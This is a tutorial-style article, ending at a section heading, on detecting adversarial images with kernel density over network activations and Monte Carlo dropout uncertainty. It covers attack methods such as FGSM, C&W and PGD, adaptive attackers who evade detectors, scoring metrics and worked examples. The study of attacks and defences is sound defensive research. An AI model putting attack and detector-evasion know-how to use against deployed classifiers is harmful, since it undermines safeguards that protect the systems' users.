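# Kernel density and dropout uncertainty as detectors of adversarial inputs

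## What is an adversarial input, and what must a detector do?

An adversarial input is one that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a classifier gives it the wrong label. Most of the research concerns images. The altered image looks the same as the original to a person, but the neural network that labelled the original correctly gives the altered one a different label. A detector is a rule that runs beside the classifier and either accepts an input or flags it as adversarial. *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (Feinman, Curtin and colleagues, 2017) proposed a detector that uses a kernel density estimate and a measure of uncertainty, both computed from the network itself.

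### From pixels to a label

MNIST is a standard collection of 70,000 handwritten digits, each stored as 28 × 28 grey pixels. A network that reads these digits receives each image as 784 numbers between 0 and 1 and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of constants and applies a simple non-linear function to every result, most often the ReLU, which turns negative values into zero. The units in the layers between input and output are called hidden units, and their values for a given image are called activations. If the last hidden layer has, say, 128 units, each image corresponds to a point in a 128-dimensional activation space. Feinman and colleagues measure density in this space.

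The final layer yields one number per class, ten for the ten digits. These numbers are the logits, and they can have any size and sign. The softmax function turns the logits $z$ into probabilities,

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}},$$

and the classifier gives the image the label with the largest probability. With three classes and logits of 5, 2 and 0, the probabilities come to about 94.6%, 4.7% and 0.6%.

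Training sets the network's weights using an optimiser, which computes a loss, usually minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the true class. The optimiser then computes the gradient of the loss, which shows how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight. It moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process. The trained network can be very accurate. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) used one network that labels 99.4% of MNIST digits correctly and another that reaches 91.5% on CIFAR-10, a harder set of 60,000 small colour images of ten kinds of object, such as trucks and airplanes.

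Training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights. An attacker can instead hold the weights fixed and compute the gradient with respect to the pixels, which shows how to change the image so that the network gets it wrong.

### Small changes, wrong labels

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). Given an image and a chosen wrong label, they searched for the smallest change to the image that would make the network output that label while keeping every pixel within its permitted range. They succeeded for every image they tried, on every network they studied, and the altered images were hard to tell from the originals by eye. In one of their examples, AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labels various altered photographs as ostriches.

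The direction of a change to an input matters much more than its size. Szegedy and colleagues also added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to MNIST digits, whose pixels range from 0 to 1. The digits became hardly readable, but a network still classified 51% of them correctly. On adversarial inputs with a distortion of about 0.06, accuracy was zero.

One explanation, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), is that many small changes add up. Suppose a unit sums $n$ pixels, each multiplied by a weight of average size $m$. If every pixel shifts by $\epsilon$, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, the sum grows by $\epsilon m n$. With 784 pixels, a shift of 0.1 and an average weight of 0.1, the sum grows by 7.84, more than twice the gap between the two leading logits in the example above, although no pixel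 has moved by more than a tenth of its range. The effect can be greater in larger images, because $n$ grows while $\epsilon$ need not. Researchers still dispute whether this is the whole cause. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reviews several rival explanations and leaves the question open.

Networks can also be wrong with high confidence. In one of Goodfellow and colleagues' tests, an MNIST network mislabelled 89.4% of the adversarial inputs, and its average confidence on them was 97.6%. The most obvious detector flags any input whose largest softmax probability is low. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) uses this score to detect ordinary errors and unfamiliar inputs, but it is little help against an attacker who can push the probability above 95%.

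An attacker does not always need access to the network under attack, because adversarial inputs made to fool one network often fool another, which is called transfer. In Szegedy and colleagues' MNIST experiments, between 2% and 87% of adversarial inputs transferred, depending on the pair of networks. Adversarial images can also fool a classifier when seen through a camera. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, printed adversarial images, photographed the prints with a phone and found that a large fraction still fooled the classifier.

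Distortion is the size of the difference between the altered input and the original, and researchers measure it in three main ways. The $L_0$ distance counts the pixels that differ, the $L_2$ distance is the Euclidean length of the change, and the $L_\infty$ distance is the largest change to any single pixel. If an attacker shifts all 784 pixels of a digit by 0.1, the $L_0$ distance is 784, the $L_2$ distance is 2.8 and the $L_\infty$ distance is 0.1. If the attacker flips one pixel from black to white, all three equal 1. None of these distances matches human perception perfectly, as Carlini and Wagner (2016) concede in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, but a small value generally means that the two images look alike. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still describes an adversarial input as a natural-looking input at a very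 small distance from a real one.

An attack is untargeted if any wrong label will do, and targeted if the attacker wants a particular one. Five attacks recur in the literature on detectors:

- The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, moves every pixel once by the same amount $\epsilon$, in whichever direction raises the loss.
- The basic iterative method (BIM), from Kurakin and colleagues, repeats that move in small steps and clips the result so that no pixel ends up more than $\epsilon$ from where it began.
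- The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), from Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, changes only the few pixels that do most to raise the probability of the target class; on MNIST it succeeded 97% of the time and altered about 4% of the pixels on average.
- The Carlini-Wagner attack (C&W) uses gradient descent to minimise $\|x'-x\|_2^2 + c\,\ell(x')$, where the second term falls as the target's logit overtakes the others, and a setting $\kappa$ fixes how large a lead the attacker wants.
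- Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made a standard test, takes repeated gradient steps as BIM does, but starts from random points within the permitted distortion and can restart many times.

The Carlini-Wagner formula is for the $L_2$ version of the attack, which also has $L_0$ and $L_\infty$ versions. FGSM was designed for speed, and its inputs usually carry more distortion than necessary. Catching only FGSM inputs is therefore weak evidence that a detector works.

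### Why researchers turned to detection

The natural defense is to build a classifier that labels adversarial inputs correctly, but early attempts failed. For example, defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened output probabilities of a first, cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but the attacks Carlini and Wagner published in 2016 succeeded against it every time.

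Adversarial training, which adds adversarial inputs with their correct labels to the training data, did better. Goodfellow and colleagues used it to cut an MNIST network's error on FGSM inputs from 89.4% to 17.9%, though the network was still highly confident in its remaining mistakes. Mądry and colleagues trained against PGD and reported that, under the strongest attacks they tried, accuracy was above 89% on MNIST but only 46% on CIFAR-10.

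In 2017, Carlini and Wagner judged that no defence had yet managed to classify adversarial inputs correctly. This slightly understates the success of Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, but it fairly reflects how researchers saw the problem at the time. Carlini and Wagner give this difficulty as the reason researchers had turned to detection, with seven papers proposing ten detectors in about a year. Detection looked easier because a detector only has to separate altered inputs from the rest, without working out what each picture really shows. The system can then reject whatever the detector flags.

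Feinman and colleagues assumed that adversarial inputs lie away from the thin region near which natural data gather, so they measured how densely training images of the predicted class surround an input in activation space. They also measured how much the network's output varies when dropout (a training technique that switches off units at random) stays on at test time, because this variation might reveal adversarial inputs too close to the training data for the density measure to detect.

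How well such a detector works depends on the attacker. Papernot and colleagues had already ranked attackers by their knowledge of the classifier, from those who have its weights and training data to those who have only seen some of its inputs and outputs. A different kind of knowledge matters for detectors, and Carlini and Wagner distinguish three cases.

The unaware attacker ("zero-knowledge adversary") attacks the classifier without knowing that a detector is present. The adaptive attacker ("perfect-knowledge adversary") knows the detector and all its parameters, and searches for an input that fools both the detector and the classifier, typically by adding a term for the detector to the loss that the attack minimises. The limited-knowledge attacker knows which method the defender uses and how the defender trained it, but has neither the trained detector nor the exact training data. This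 attacker trains a substitute on separate data of similar size and quality, attacks the substitute with full knowledge of it, and relies on the resulting inputs to fool the real system too.

If a detector misses inputs from an unaware attacker, it also fails against better-informed attackers, who can make the same inputs. A detector that withstands a properly built adaptive attack should also withstand an attacker who knows less. The limited-knowledge case is therefore worth testing only when the detector stops the unaware attacker but not the adaptive one.

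### How to score a detector

A detector of this kind computes a score for each input and flags the input if the score exceeds a threshold. Its true positive rate, or detection rate, is the share of adversarial inputs that it flags. Its false positive rate is the share of other inputs that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate over all thresholds, and the area under it (ROC-AUC) summarizes the curve as a single number.

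The ROC-AUC is the probability that a randomly drawn adversarial input gets a higher score than a randomly drawn negative one, with ties counted as one half. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) defines it this way for the closely related task of detecting out-of-distribution inputs. Suppose two adversarial inputs score 0.9 and 0.4, and three natural ones score 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. That makes six pairs. The input at 0.9 scores higher than all three natural inputs, which adds 3. The input at 0.4 scores higher than one and ties with another, which adds 1.5. The ROC-AUC is therefore 4.5 out of 6, or 75%. Chance gives 50% and a perfect detector 100%. Feinman and colleagues report 85% to 93%.

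A detector's measured performance depends on which inputs count as negatives. Feinman and colleagues include noisy images as well as clean ones, so their detector has to tell deliberate changes from random ones of about the same size. A detector evaluated with only clean images as negatives doesn't have to make that distinction.

Another common measure is the false positive rate at 95% detection. The evaluator sets the threshold so that the detector catches 95% of the adversarial inputs, then measures the share of negatives it flags. *An Effective Baseline for Robustness to Distributional Shift* (2021) follows this convention, with abnormal inputs as the positive class. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) instead treats normal inputs as the positives, so its figure is the share of abnormal inputs the detector accepts when it accepts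 95% of normal ones. Figures from the two conventions are not interchangeable, even though they have the same name.

Neither ROC-AUC nor the false positive rate at 95% detection is enough by itself. A detector that ranks 90% of adversarial inputs above every natural one and the remaining 10% below every natural one has a ROC-AUC of 90%. It can catch 90% of attacks without a false alarm, but to reach 95% detection it must flag every natural input. A second detector that ranks 10% of natural inputs above every adversarial one and the rest below also has a ROC-AUC of 90%. Its false positive rate at 95% detection is only 10%, but it cannot catch any attacks until it has flagged that 10% of natural inputs. Which detector is better depends on how many false alarms the operator can tolerate.

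Often very few of a detector's alarms are correct, because attacks may be rare. If 10 of 10,000 inputs are adversarial, a detector with a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 1% flags, on average, 9.5 of the adversarial inputs and 99.9 of the other 9,990. Only about 9% of these roughly 109 alarms are correct. A true positive rate of 100% would barely change this share. For half the alarms to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1%.

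The one-in-a-thousand figure is an assumption, and a busy attacker could raise it. But the problem is old in computer security. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that, for the same reason, the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for systems that watch computers for break-ins.

ROC-AUC does not reflect this because it does not depend on how common attacks are. *An Effective Baseline for Robustness to Distributional Shift* considers that an advantage. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* considers it a weakness when one class is much rarer than the other, and adds a measure based on precision, the share of alarms that are correct (9% in the example above).

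## How does a density estimate over a network's activations score an input?

Feinman and colleagues proposed a density score that measures how closely an input resembles the training examples of its predicted class. If an attacker alters a handwritten 3 so that the network labels it 8, the detector compares the altered image's activations with those of the 8s in the training set.

### Calculating the score

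Write $\phi(x)$ for the last-hidden-layer activations of an input $x$. Suppose the network predicts class $t$, and let $X_t$ be the set of training examples with that label. The detector computes the Euclidean distance $d$ from $\phi(x)$ to the activations of every example in $X_t$ and converts each distance into a similarity with a Gaussian kernel, $\exp(-d^2/\sigma^2)$. The kernel equals 1 at distance zero and falls towards 0 as the distance grows. The bandwidth $\sigma$ sets how quickly it falls. The density estimate is the average of these similarities:

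$$\hat f(x) = \frac{1}{|X_t|}\sum_{x_i \in X_t} \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|\phi(x)-\phi(x_i)\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

The detector then takes the negative logarithm, $s(x) = -\log \hat f(x)$, so that a higher score means a more suspicious input, and flags the input if $s(x)$ exceeds a threshold. One way to set the threshold is to score natural images that the network did not train on and pick the value that only 1% of them exceed, which gives a false positive rate of about 1%. The logarithm preserves the order of the inputs, so it does not affect the ROC-AUC, but it keeps the numbers manageable, because densities can differ by hundreds of orders of magnitude.

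The sum includes only training examples from the predicted class. Otherwise, an altered 3 that the network misclassified as an 8 would get a high density if its activations stayed among those of the training 3s.

$\hat f$ is not strictly a probability density, because it does not integrate to 1. A true density over $D$ activations would divide it by $(\pi\sigma^2)^{D/2}$, but this factor is the same for every input, so it does not affect detection. Feinman and colleagues also give a version that sums the similarities without dividing by the size of the class. This is harmless when all classes are the same size. Otherwise, a class with twice as many examples gets twice the sum at the same typical distance, and under a single threshold its inputs look less suspicious than they should. Carlini and Wagner's paper prints the kernel without the minus sign, which matters to anyone implementing the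 score from it.

### Why activations and not pixels

Pixel distance is a poor guide to what an image shows. If a vertical stroke one pixel wide and 20 pixels tall moves one pixel to the side, the digit stays the same, but 40 pixels flip between black and white, an $L_2$ distance of 6.3. Carlini and Wagner's attack needed an average distortion of only 2.05 to change the label of an MNIST digit. A density estimate over pixels would therefore largely reflect the position and thickness of the strokes, and in colour photographs also the background.

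The later layers of a trained network discard much of this variation. Feinman and colleagues expected each class to occupy a simpler, flatter region there than in pixel space. The last hidden layer also has a manageable number of dimensions.

Another reason to use the last hidden layer is that the logits are a linear function of its activations, so an attack can change the label only by moving the activations across a boundary between two classes. The density score can then show whether they have landed among the training examples of the new class. The classifier's output doesn't show this, because the region it assigns to a class can extend without limit, while the training activations fill only a small part of it.

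### A worked example

Suppose the last hidden layer has two units and the predicted class has three training examples, with activations (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1). One test input has activations (0.5,0.5), in the middle of the training examples, and another has (3,3).

The first input lies at a squared distance of 0.5 from all three examples. With $\sigma = 1$, its density is $e^{-0.5}$, or about 0.61. The second input lies at squared distances of 18, 13 and 13, so its density is $(e^{-18} + 2e^{-13})/3$, or about 0.0000015. The table shows the densities for three bandwidths, with their negative logarithms in brackets.

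| Activations | σ = 0.1 | σ = 1 | σ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 2 × 10⁻²² (50) | 0.61 (0.5) | 0.95 (0.06) |
| (3, 3) | 2 × 10⁻⁵⁶⁵ (1,300) | 0.0000015 (13.4) | 0.20 (1.6) |

With $\sigma = 1$, any threshold between 0.5 and 13.4 separates the two inputs. The softmax probability would be higher for (3,3), the input that resembles nothing in the training set, if the logit of the predicted class were the sum of the two activations and a single rival class had a logit of 0. The network would then give the predicted class a probability of 73% at (0.5,0.5) and 99.8% at (3,3).

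### What the bandwidth does

The first input's density is about 400,000 times the second's when $\sigma = 1$, but less than five times when $\sigma = 3$. With $\sigma = 0.1$, even the input in the middle of the training examples has a density close to zero. Feinman and colleagues write that a bandwidth that is too small gives a "spiky" estimate with gaps between the training examples, and that one that is too large gives an overly smooth estimate.

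Too large a bandwidth can also rank inputs in the wrong order. Suppose a class has two groups of training examples along a line, half at 0 and half at 10. With $\sigma = 1$, the density is 0.5 at 0 and almost zero at 5, where there are no examples. With $\sigma = 10$, it is 0.68 at 0 and 0.78 at 5, so an input at 5 scores as more typical of the class than the training examples do.

The detector reduces to a simpler one at either extreme of the bandwidth $\sigma$. When $\sigma$ is very small, the closest training example dominates the sum, so the score ranks inputs by distance to their nearest neighbour. When $\sigma$ is very large, the density is approximately 1 minus the mean squared distance to the training examples divided by $\sigma^2$, which ranks inputs by distance from the class average. Carlini and Wagner describe the detector as effectively a nearest-neighbour classifier that uses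 a neural network to extract features. Their description fits best at small bandwidths.

### How researchers choose it

Feinman and colleagues suggest choosing the bandwidth that maximises the log-likelihood of the training data. The calculation has to leave each example out of its own estimate or use separate data, because otherwise the narrowest kernel always gives the highest likelihood by placing a peak on every training example. *TUTOR* (2020), which uses kernel density estimates to generate synthetic training data, picks the bandwidth that gives a separate validation set the highest likelihood. The constant $(\pi\sigma^2)^{D/2}$, which is irrelevant to detection, matters when choosing the bandwidth because without it a wider kernel would always raise the score.

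Choosing the bandwidth by likelihood favors one that fits natural data well, but this does not guarantee that it separates natural from adversarial inputs. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) instead tunes the bandwidth to maximize the accuracy of a classifier built from the kernels, assuming that the same value will also work for detecting out-of-distribution inputs. This worked well in the paper's experiments, though the paper also warns that there is "still no silver bullet".

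The most direct way to choose the bandwidth is to tune it for detection. Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, searched bandwidths between 0 and 10 and kept the one with the highest ROC-AUC averaged over five attacks. This requires adversarial inputs, so the chosen bandwidth depends on which attacks the defender thought to include.

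Feinman and colleagues do not report the bandwidths they used, but later experiments with their score do, and the values vary considerably. The review *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021) retested the detector on four data sets, including SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Tiny ImageNet (small colour photographs in 200 classes). In *Towards Robust Detection of Adversarial Examples*, Pang, Du and colleagues (2017) used the score to test a new way of training networks, but their figure in the table is for ordinary training.

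| Data set | Ma and colleagues | *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* | Pang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3.79 | 1.26 | 1.96 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 1.96 |
| SVHN | 1.0 | 1.0 | – |
| Tiny ImageNet | – | 0.26 | – |

These numbers are not directly comparable. Pang and colleagues set $\sigma^2 = 1/0.26$, so 0.26 multiplies the squared distance in their kernel, whereas elsewhere it is the bandwidth itself. Many papers, including *Unlearning Evaluation through Subset Statistical Independence* (2026), also write the kernel as $\exp(-d^2/2\sigma^2)$. A bandwidth of 1 in that form is equivalent to 1.41 in the form used here.

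Even with the same formula, a bandwidth is hard to interpret without knowing the network, because it depends on the scale of the activations. If every activation doubled, the bandwidth would have to double too. *What is Flagged in Uncertainty Quantification?* (2022) avoids part of this problem by rescaling each feature to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then using a bandwidth of 1. The median heuristic instead sets the bandwidth from the median distance between pairs of examples, so it adjusts to the scale of the activations.

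Ma and colleagues found that the density detector's ROC-AUC varied with the bandwidth and that the best bandwidth differed greatly between data sets. *LMD3* (2024) also found that bandwidth mattered, in this case for a language model. The study planted paraphrases of some test questions in the model's training data, then measured how densely the training data surrounded the test questions. The difference in density between questions with paraphrases and those without shrank steadily as the bandwidth increased.

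*USAD* (2026) seems to contradict this. It varied the bandwidth from a quarter of the median-heuristic value to four times that value, and the power of its main test to detect adversarial inputs changed by at most 0.008. But *USAD* compares sets of images, 100 against 50 in this experiment, and averaging over many images can hide errors that matter when a detector scores one image at a time.

### Which adversarial inputs density can catch

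Each class has its own part of the data manifold, the thin region near which natural data gather. Feinman and colleagues distinguish three situations for an adversarial input that lies off the manifold:

- The input is far from the region of the class that the network wrongly predicts. Few training examples of that class are nearby, so the density is low and the detector catches it.
- The input is near the wrong class's region, but far from the decision boundary. Feinman and colleagues draw this as a "pocket" in the region, surrounded by genuine examples. Density is likely to miss it, and they expect such inputs to be very hard to detect.
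- The input is near the wrong class's region and also near the decision boundary, with the original class close by on the other side. Density is again likely to miss it, but a measure of the network's uncertainty may catch it.

In the worked example, suppose that an adversarial input has activations (1,1) and that an unusual but natural member of the class has (0,2). With $\sigma = 1$, the adversarial input's density is 0.29 and the natural input's is 0.13, so any threshold that catches the adversarial input also flags the natural one. An adversarial input can therefore pass the detector without lying on the data manifold, as long as it is closer to the manifold than the least typical natural inputs that the operator is willing to accept.

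Feinman and colleagues ran BIM on a few MNIST digits and, after each iteration, estimated the image's density under its original class and under the class the network finally predicted. The first density fell and the second rose, and the curves usually crossed near the iteration where the predicted label changed. They concluded that the attack moves an image out of the correct class's region and towards the wrong class's region without reaching it.

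The plot supports the first half of that conclusion better than the second. It shows movement towards the wrong class, but the density would also rise if the attack were moving the input towards a region where the detector no longer works. How far the attack gets depends on the data and the method of attack. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner compared each test image with its closest adversarial counterpart and found that the adversarial image had the higher density 80% of the time.

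Kernel density also does not capture how the neighbours are arranged. Ma and colleagues constructed an example in which a normal and an adversarial point each have 50 neighbours within the same distance, the same average distance to those neighbours and the same kernel density of 0.92. The adversarial point's neighbours spread out in more directions, and Ma and colleagues' own measure, local intrinsic dimensionality, detects this difference.

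### High dimensions and small classes

Density estimation is harder in many dimensions than two-dimensional examples suggest. Suppose a layer has $D$ independent activations, each rescaled to follow a standard normal distribution. The squared distance between two random examples then averages $2D$, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{8D}$. For two activations, the average and standard deviation are both 4, so some pairs are close and others far apart. For 128 activations, the average is 256 and the standard deviation is only 32, so nearly all pairs are about 16 apart, with a standard deviation of about 1. With a bandwidth of 1, a typical example contributes $e^{-256}$, and the score depends almost entirely on the closest example.

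A wider kernel brings more neighbours back into the estimate. For this reason, *Unlearning Evaluation through Subset Statistical Independence* considers a second rule, which sets the bandwidth to the square root of the number of activations. In its form of the kernel, a typical neighbour in the example above would then contribute $e^{-1}$, or 0.37. But with a wide kernel and nearly equal distances, the estimate loses much of its local detail. *Information Plane Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Matrix-Based Renyi's Entropy* (2019) notes that rules of thumb for the bandwidth often fail on such high-dimensional data. It chooses the width at which the similarities between examples best match their class labels.

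In high dimensions, a kernel density estimate improves very slowly with more data. For a smooth density and the best possible bandwidth, its mean squared error shrinks in proportion to $n^{-4/(4+D)}$, where $n$ is the number of examples and $D$ is the number of dimensions. Halving the error takes about 2.4 times as much data in one dimension and more than eight billion times as much in 128.

This overstates the difficulty for a detector, for two reasons. The activations of a trained network are far from independent, so they vary in fewer directions than the layer has units. A detector also only has to rank inputs correctly, and a poor density estimate may be enough for that. But it would be a mistake to treat the score as an accurate measurement of how likely an input is.

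The right bandwidth also depends on the number of training examples per class. Feinman and colleagues point out that a larger training set permits a smaller bandwidth without making the estimate spiky. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, while Tiny ImageNet has 500. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* used the same bandwidth for both, and on Tiny ImageNet the combined density and uncertainty detector failed to learn to recognise several attacks. The review gives an unsuitable bandwidth as one reason, and classes with fewer examples do normally need a wider kernel. But the two experiments also used different networks, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the bandwidth.

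The same review adds that density estimation needs reasonably clean data. If the training set contains a 3 labelled as an 8, an adversarial 3 that the network classifies as an 8 may have a close neighbour in the predicted class. With a small bandwidth, that single neighbour can be enough to lower the adversarial image's score substantially.

### Cost and the choice of layer

This detector has to keep the activations of every training example, whereas a classifier can discard its training set after training. For CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and a layer of 128 units, that is 6.4 million numbers, or about 26 megabytes at four bytes each. To score one input, the detector computes 5,000 distances, one to each training example of the predicted class.

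Pang and colleagues consider this a small burden, and on data sets of this size they are right. Ma and colleagues warn that searching the whole training set for neighbours can require too much computation when the data are large and high-dimensional, and they compute their own measure from random batches of 100 examples. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* likewise cut ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, to 75,000 images to speed up one of its experiments. Sampling saves time and memory but leaves fewer examples per class, which makes the estimate noisier.

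The last hidden layer is a reasonable default, though Feinman and colleagues justify it mainly by intuition. Ma and colleagues provide some indirect support. In a 12-layer CIFAR-10 network, their measure, local intrinsic dimensionality, began to distinguish adversarial inputs only in the fully connected layers near the end, and did so most clearly at the softmax output. Kernel density might behave differently. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) combines scores from several layers, using Mahalanobis distance instead of a kernel estimate.

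## How does dropout at test time measure uncertainty?

Feinman and colleagues added dropout uncertainty to catch adversarial inputs that the density score misses. To show how uncertainty differs from density, they use the example of a curve fitted to a few points. Two test inputs are equally far from their nearest training points, but the model is much less certain about one than the other.

### Dropout in training and at test time

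Dropout began as a way to reduce overfitting, in which a network learns details of its training data that do not carry over to new data. For each training example, dropout sets each hidden unit to zero with a fixed probability, the dropout rate, so the network cannot rely on any one combination of units. At test time, the network usually keeps every unit on and multiplies the weights by the share of units that were active in training, so the same input always gives the same output.

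Monte Carlo dropout keeps switching units off at random at test time and runs the same input through the network many times. Suppose a network with a dropout rate of 0.5 chooses between two classes, and eight units in its last hidden layer contribute to the difference between the two logits. For input A, every unit adds 1 to the difference. For input B, four units add 5 each and the other four subtract 3 each. With all units on and the weights halved, the difference is 4 for both inputs, so the softmax gives the predicted class a probability of 98.2% in both cases.

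With dropout on, the difference still averages 4 for both inputs, but its standard deviation is 1.4 for A and 5.8 for B. A's label never flips, while B's flips in about a quarter of the runs. Repeated runs with dropout can therefore reveal that a confident prediction depends on large contributions that have opposite signs, which a run without dropout doesn't show.

### What the repeated runs sample

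A Bayesian model does not settle on one set of weights. It starts from a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible setting of the weights $\omega$, and uses the training data $D$ to turn the prior into a posterior, which favours the settings that explain the data well. To classify an input, it averages the predictions of all settings, weighted by the posterior:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, \omega)\, p(\omega \mid D)\, d\omega.$$

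All the plausible settings agree where the data determine the answer, but they may disagree far from the data. Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a neural network, so researchers approximate it. Variational inference replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution $q$ and adjusts $q$ to minimise the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much $q$ differs from the posterior.

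Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, chose a $q$ from which every draw is a network with some units missing. Each weight matrix has the form

$$W_i = M_i \cdot \mathrm{diag}(z_i),$$

where $M_i$ contains the learned weights and $z_i$ is a random vector of zeros and ones. A zero removes one unit by setting a column of weights to zero. Fitting this $q$ to the posterior means minimising

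$$-\int q(\omega) \log p(Y \mid X, \omega)\, d\omega + \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p),$$

where $X$ and $Y$ are the training inputs and labels and $p$ in the KL term is the prior. The integral penalises networks that fit the training data badly, and the KL term penalises a $q$ that is far from the prior. Gal and Ghahramani estimated the integral with a single random network for each training example, which gives the usual training loss with dropout. They approximated the KL term with a sum of squared weights, which is weight decay, a common penalty that keeps weights small.

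Ordinary training with dropout and weight decay therefore already minimises an approximation of the Bayesian objective. On this interpretation, each test-time run draws one network from $q$, and the spread of the predictions estimates how much the predictions of plausible networks differ. The 2023 tutorial *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* still explains the method this way.

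The underlying Bayesian model is a deep Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions. The properties of this process depend on the network's design. Gal and Ghahramani trained networks on measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide and had them predict beyond the end of the training data. The spread of predictions across runs kept growing with distance from the data with ReLU units but levelled off with tanh, a function that flattens out for large inputs. At a point far from the data, a ReLU network without test-time dropout confidently predicted an implausible value. Leaving dropout on did not correct the prediction, but the wide spread indicated that it was unreliable.

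They also rotated a handwritten 1 in steps to make 12 images, then ran each image 100 times through a network trained on MNIST. The network labelled the first five images 1, the next two 5 and the last five 7. For the images in the middle, the logits of the leading classes overlapped from run to run, and the probability of the predicted class could fall almost anywhere between 0 and 1.

### Variance, entropy and mutual information

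Feinman and colleagues run each input $T = 50$ times. If $\hat y_i$ is the vector of class probabilities from run $i$, their dropout uncertainty is

$$U(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} \hat y_i^{\top}\hat y_i - \left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\hat y_i\right)^{\!\top}\!\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\hat y_i\right).$$

The uncertainty score is the variance of each class's probability across the dropout runs, summed over the classes. Feinman and colleagues take the mean over the classes instead, which divides every score by the number of classes and leaves the ranking of inputs unchanged.

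Gal and Ghahramani's formula for the variance includes an additional constant, which Feinman and colleagues eliminate by training without weight decay. The constant would not affect how inputs rank by uncertainty. But weight decay is the part of the loss that corresponds to the KL term, so training without it weakens the link to the Bayesian argument.

Fifty runs give a fairly rough estimate of the variance. If the outputs followed a normal distribution, the standard error of that estimate would be about 20% of the variance with 50 runs, 47% with 10 and 4% with 1,000. Gal and Ghahramani used 1,000 runs for their plots but considered 10 enough for a reasonable estimate. They noted that the runs can be done in parallel, so they need not take noticeably longer than a single prediction. *Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) says that parallel runs may be impossible on limited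 hardware, where Monte Carlo dropout is clearly slower than a single prediction.

Other measures use entropy, $H(p) = -\sum_j p_j \ln p_j$, which is 0 when one class has all the probability and largest when all classes are equally likely. Let $p_i$ be the prediction from run $i$ and $\hat p$ the average over the runs.

- Predictive entropy is the entropy of the average prediction, $H(\hat p)$.
- Expected entropy is the average of the entropies of the individual runs, $\frac{1}{T}\sum_i H(p_i)$.
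- Mutual information is the predictive entropy minus the expected entropy. It measures how much learning the true label would tell us about the network's weights.

Suppose there are two classes and four runs. The runs all give (0.5, 0.5) for an ambiguous input, but alternate between (1, 0) and (0, 1) for a disputed one.

| Measure | Ambiguous input | Disputed input |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive entropy | ln 2 (0.69) | ln 2 (0.69) |
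| Expected entropy | ln 2 (0.69) | 0 |
| Mutual information | 0 | ln 2 (0.69) |
| Variance $U$ | 0 | 0.5 |

The average prediction is (0.5, 0.5) in both cases, so predictive entropy is the same for both. The ambiguous input might be a digit halfway between a 1 and a 7, to which every version of the network assigns equal probabilities. More training data would not reduce this kind of uncertainty, which statisticians call aleatoric. For the disputed input, each version is certain but different versions predict different classes, which suggests that the training data did not determine the answer. This is epistemic uncertainty, which mutual information and variance measure.

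Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, showed how the two are related. If $p - 1$ replaces $\ln p$ in the formula for mutual information, as in the first step of a series expansion, each term $p \ln p$ becomes $p^2 - p$. The terms in $p$ cancel, because the runs and their average contain the same total probability, and what remains is

$$\sum_j \left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_i p_{ij}^2 - \hat p_j^2\right),$$

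where $p_{ij}$ is the probability of class $j$ in run $i$. This is exactly $U$. Smith and Gal suggest that the variance, which they call "ad-hoc", detects adversarial inputs because it approximates mutual information.

The approximation is accurate only for probabilities near 1, and the two measures can rank inputs differently. If an input's runs alternate between (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6), its variance and mutual information are both 0.02. If they alternate between (1, 0) and (0.9, 0.1), the variance is 0.005 but the mutual information is 0.036. Mutual information gives more weight than variance does to disagreement about an unlikely class. This difference could matter for adversarial inputs, which often receive very confident predictions.

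### Why mutual information suits this task

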